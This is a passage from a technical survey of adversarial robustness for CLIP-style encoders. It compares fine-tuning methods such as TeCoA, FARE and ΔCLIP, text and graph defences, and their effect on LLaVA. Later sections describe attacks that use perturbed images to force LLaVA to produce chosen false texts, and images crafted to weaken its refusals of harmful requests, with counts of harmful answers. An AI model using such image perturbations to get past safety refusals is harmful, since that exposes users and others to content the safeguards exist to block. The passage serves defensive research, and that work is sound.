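Schlarmann and colleagues saw two problems with TeCoA. Its loss covers only the ImageNet classes, so fine-tuning can distort the encoder's response to everything else. The loss also uses cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, so training can change the lengths of CLIP's vectors. Many larger models that use these vectors depend on their lengths.

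Their method, FARE, avoids text altogether. It keeps a frozen copy of the original image encoder, φ_org, and trains the new encoder φ to reproduce its vectors under attack:

$$L_{\mathrm{FARE}} = \max_{\lVert z-x\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\; \lVert \varphi(z)-\varphi_{\mathrm{org}}(x)\rVert_2^2$$

Here z is the perturbed image. PGD searches for the z whose vector is farthest from the clean image's original vector, and training reduces that distance. As in DeACL, an existing encoder is the teacher, so the loss needs no labels or negatives. Fine-tuning took two passes through ImageNet and used about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

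This also protects classes that the fine-tuning never mentioned. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that, for any text t,

$$\left|\cos(\varphi(x),\psi(t))-\cos(\varphi_{\mathrm{org}}(x),\psi(t))\right| \le \frac{2\,\lVert\varphi(x)-\varphi_{\mathrm{org}}(x)\rVert_2}{\max\left(\lVert\varphi(x)\rVert_2,\lVert\varphi_{\mathrm{org}}(x)\rVert_2\right)}$$

The inequality holds for any two image vectors, including when one comes from a perturbed image. If the longer vector has length 10 and the distance between the two is 0.5, the similarity to any text changes by at most 0.1, so a class that led all its rivals by more than 0.2 stays in the lead. As with the earlier margin condition, the guarantee depends on PGD finding the largest distance.

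### What each method does to zero-shot accuracy

Schlarmann and colleagues compared the methods on ViT-L/14, the version of CLIP's image encoder that many larger models use. The first three result columns are averages over the 13 zero-shot datasets:

| Encoder and training budget | Standard | Robust, 2/255 | Robust, 4/255 | ImageNet, standard | ImageNet, robust at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
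| Original CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 74.9% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% | 80.2% | 37.3% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% | 74.2% | 16.6% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% | 75.2% | 44.3% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% | 70.4% | 33.3% |

TeCoA does best on ImageNet, whose labels it trains on, and loses far more accuracy on other datasets. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, it cut standard accuracy on Stanford Cars, a dataset of car models, from 77.9% to 37.9%, while FARE reduced it to 63.8%.

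At the same training budget, FARE's advantage over TeCoA on the zero-shot datasets is mainly in standard accuracy, where it leads by about seven points. Under attack at 4/255, it leads by 0.5 points, almost entirely because of PCAM, a two-class set of medical images. FARE scores 50.2% on PCAM under attack and TeCoA scores 44.0%, but every encoder's standard accuracy there is close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without PCAM, the averages under attack are 31.0% for FARE and 30.9% for TeCoA.

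FARE's advantage is clearer when the comparison spans training budgets, because FARE trained at 4/255 beats TeCoA trained at 2/255 on all three zero-shot averages, even when PCAM is excluded. FARE therefore offers a better trade-off for someone who doesn't know the final classes in advance. This does not show that negatives are harmful, because the two methods also differ in their use of labels and in how they measure distance.

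### Combining the two ideas

Later methods often combine a loss like TeCoA's with a penalty for moving away from the original model. In *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, Sibo Wang and colleagues (2024) warn that direct adversarial fine-tuning may overfit. Their method, PMG-AFT, adds a penalty that keeps the predictions close to the original model's.

AdvFLYP uses the kind of data CLIP was originally trained on. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes it as contrastive fine-tuning on web images and captions, with penalties for changes in both the vectors and the predictions. The paper's own method, TRAG, sets a separate limit on how far each image's vector may move, based on how the original text encoder responds.

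Recent gains over FARE in standard accuracy are modest. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports an average improvement of 2.5% across 15 datasets. In its tests with an attack budget of 1/255, FARE averaged 52.75% standard accuracy and 30.64% under AutoAttack. Both figures are well below FARE's in the table above despite the smaller budget, probably because the networks and datasets differ.

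### Larger models that reuse the encoder

LLaVA and OpenFlamingo can describe images and answer questions about them. Each connects CLIP's image encoder to a language model, so an attack on the encoder can change the system's output. Schlarmann and colleagues replaced the encoder with a robust one and left everything else unchanged.

Replacing LLaVA's image encoder tests FARE's main design choice, because the rest of the system was built to use the original encoder's vectors. On clean images, LLaVA's average score over two captioning and two question-answering datasets was 76.2 with the original encoder, 65.0 with FARE and 55.2 with TeCoA, with the latter two trained at 4/255. Under attack at 4/255, the average was 1.0 with the original encoder, 26.3 with FARE and 24.0 with TeCoA. These averages mix percentages with a captioning score that can exceed 100, so they are useful only for comparing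 the encoders.

On VQAv2, a question-answering dataset, TeCoA was slightly more robust than FARE at 4/255, with 31.7% against 30.5%, but FARE was five points more accurate without an attack. OpenFlamingo benefited less from either encoder. At 4/255, its average score was 14.3 with FARE and 13.7 with TeCoA.

Robust encoders were much better at stopping attacks that aim for one exact output. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA produce six chosen texts, such as a false warning about financial markets, using 25 images for each. With a perturbation budget of 2/255, the attack succeeded all 150 times against the original encoder. It never succeeded against TeCoA or FARE encoders trained at 4/255, even with a budget of 4/255 and 10,000 steps.

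Stopping an attacker from getting a chosen output is easier than keeping the output correct. LLaVA may still describe an attacked image poorly, and with TeCoA, its descriptions were often worse even for clean images. TeCoA also made LLaVA more likely to report objects that were not in the picture. On a test of such errors, where higher is better, LLaVA scored 84.5 with the original encoder, 76.3 with FARE and 72.2 with TeCoA. FARE and TeCoA were both trained at 4/255.

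### Adversarial pretraining from scratch

Fine-tuning starts from an encoder with no robustness and gives it a short course on ImageNet. Zeyu Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, instead trained the image encoder on attacked images from the beginning. Their model, ΔCLIP, keeps CLIP's contrastive loss:

$$\min_{\varphi}\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\; L_{\mathrm{con}}(x+\delta,\,t)$$

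PGD perturbs the images in a batch so that they match the wrong captions, and the image encoder learns to match them with the right ones. The researchers trained the text encoder on clean data, then froze it. They also added a loss for generating captions.

Attacks on billions of images are expensive, so training starts with small images and few attack steps:

| Stage | Image size in pixels | PGD steps | Budget | Images processed |
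|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 × 112 | 2 | 4/255 | 5.12 billion |
| 2 | 224 × 224 | 3 | 4/255 | 512 million |
| 3 | 336 × 336 | 4 | 8/255 | 128 million |

If the computation per pass grows in proportion to the number of pixels, this schedule takes about a ninth of the computation that using the third stage's settings throughout would take. Training still took about a week on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips.

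Zeyu Wang and colleagues tested the models with AutoAttack's adaptive version of PGD at 4/255, on 1,000 images from each dataset. TeCoA and FARE had trained at 4/255. Standard accuracy comes first and robust accuracy second:

| Model | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | Stanford Cars | EuroSAT (satellite images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.6% / 0% | 94.9% / 0% | 79.4% / 0% | 61.4% / 0% |
| TeCoA | 74.9% / 42.5% | 78.4% / 29.7% | 37.8% / 8.5% | 22.5% / 6.5% |
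| FARE | 70.8% / 35.4% | 76.3% / 27.2% | 63.8% / 12.7% | 18.2% / 11.1% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% / 60.0% | 95.1% / 68.0% | 91.7% / 88.0% | 37.8% / 5.0% |

ΔCLIP is far more robust than the fine-tuned models on most datasets and loses little or no standard accuracy compared with the original CLIP. EuroSAT is an exception for both robustness and accuracy. The researchers attribute the fine-tuned models' weaker results to overfitting to ImageNet, which is less varied than web data.

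The comparison does not isolate the effect of adversarial pretraining, because ΔCLIP also has a larger network, larger input images and different training data. Training data alone can change accuracy a great deal. OpenCLIP is an ordinary model with the same ViT-L/14 network and image size as the original CLIP, but it was trained on different web images. It scored 89.6% on Stanford Cars, compared with 77.9% for the original. A better control would be to train ΔCLIP's network on the same data without attacks and then apply FARE.

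The Stanford Cars result is also surprising because ΔCLIP loses only 3.7 points there under attack, compared with 14.8 on ImageNet and 27.1 on CIFAR-10. Overfitting could explain why TeCoA and FARE do badly on cars, but not why an attack barely affects ΔCLIP on a task that requires telling similar cars apart. Running the remaining attacks in AutoAttack would be a useful check.

#### A second round of adversarial training

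The same researchers built a version of LLaVA around ΔCLIP. They then trained a further version on images that PGD had perturbed to make the language model predict the wrong next word. These are the results on VQAv2:

| Version of LLaVA | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 71.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 61.8% | 31.3% | 22.4% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 66.4% | 30.5% | 20.7% |
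| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 59.6% | 41.1% |
| ΔCLIP, with the second round at 8/255 | 69.5% | 61.0% | 52.4% |

Most of the robustness at 4/255 comes from the encoder. The second round adds only 1.4 points at 4/255 but 11.3 at 8/255, and it lowers accuracy on clean images by 5.3 points. The original CLIP in this table uses smaller images than ΔCLIP, which may explain why ΔCLIP does better on clean images. In a separate test with images of the same size, the original scored 76.6% and ΔCLIP 75.9%.

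The second round cannot replace robust pretraining. Applying that round to a LLaVA with an ordinary CLIP encoder made the model stop working altogether.

The second round also helps against large attacks that aim for an exact output. At 16/255, these attacks succeeded in 65.0% of attempts against the FARE version, 26.7% against the TeCoA version, and 3.3% against ΔCLIP after the second round. The researchers suspect that TeCoA scores better than FARE here because its version of LLaVA relies less on the image. A model that ignores images would resist every visual attack, so robustness figures for these systems should be reported with a measure of usefulness.

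### When the input is text

All these attacks change pixel values by small amounts. Text has no equivalent of a change of 1/255, because the smallest edit replaces, adds or removes a whole character. Attacks on text are therefore usually limited by the number of edits. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character edits that turns one into the other.

Changing an image by a few brightness levels rarely changes what it shows, but a small edit to text can change its meaning. For example, "frog" and "fog" are one edit apart, and a loss that draws their vectors together would train the encoder to ignore a difference that matters.

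*Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) introduced LEAF, which applies FARE's idea to CLIP's text encoder by training it to keep the vector of an edited text close to that of the original. On AG-News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, LEAF raised accuracy from 44.5% to 63.3% when an attacker could change one character. In tests of matching images with texts, LEAF's recall (the share of correct matches found) was on average ten points higher than that of ordinary CLIP models when the attacker could make two edits.

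LEAF changes only the text encoder, so a user can combine it with FARE's image encoder to protect both inputs. Like DeACL and FARE, it needs no negative examples, because it trains its encoder to match the outputs of one already trained contrastively.

### When the input is a graph

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that link them. For example, the nodes might be scientific papers and the edges citations. A common task is to classify each node from its own features and its neighbours. The attacker can add or remove edges, or change the features, and the budget is again the number of changes allowed.

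An edge in a graph is either present or absent, so PGD's small steps do not apply directly. The attacker has to choose which edges to add or remove. A graph with 2,000 nodes has almost two million possible edges, and there are about 3 × 10²⁹ ways to choose five of them to change.

Small changes to a graph are also hard to define. Removing one edge makes little difference to a node with 200 neighbours but cuts off a node with only one. *Towards Robust Graph Contrastive Learning* (2021) calls defining an imperceptible change to a graph an open challenge. It also argues that randomly removing edges and hiding features, as ordinary contrastive methods for graphs often do, gives poor protection because a defence needs changes that raise the training loss. Similarly, random crops of a photograph do not prepare an encoder for PGD.

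Guo, Li and colleagues (2022) introduce GraphACL in *Learning Robust Representation through Graph Adversarial Contrastive Learning*. The method creates adversarial versions of a graph, with or without labels, and trains the network so that its representations of single nodes and of the whole graph agree across versions. They report accuracy comparable to that of earlier supervised methods.

*Certifiably Robust Graph Contrastive Learning* (2023) tested RES, a defence designed to provide certified robustness, meaning a proof that no attack within a given budget can change the answer. The study added RES to three contrastive methods and tested them on two standard datasets, Cora and Pubmed. It attacked 15% of the test nodes with budgets from zero to five, using both random changes and Nettack, which selects changes to cause errors. The undefended methods lost much of their accuracy as the budget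 grew, while the versions with RES were far more stable. These results show that contrastive graph encoders can be made robust, but not that training on adversarial pairs is the best way to do it.

### Large language models

An attacker often wants a chatbot to give an answer it would normally refuse to give. Limiting the number of edits is a poor way to model this threat, because someone can completely rewrite a request without changing its purpose. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) applies contrastive methods to this problem. Any such defence needs a way to group requests, and similar wording is not a reliable guide.

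The threat is easier to measure when the attack comes through an image, because the usual pixel budget applies. Schlarmann and colleagues gave LLaVA 40 harmful requests, each with an image designed to weaken its refusals, and counted the harmful answers:

| Image encoder | No attack | 16/255 | 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 14 | 14 | 23 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 13 | 15 | 23 |

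At 16/255, the attack doubled the number of harmful answers with the original encoder but had almost no effect with the robust ones. At 64/255, it still worked against both robust encoders, though less well than against the original. Without an attack, the robust encoders did not make LLaVA more likely to refuse, since they protect only its processing of images. Schlarmann and colleagues call the test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness, because stronger attacks of this kind may be developed.
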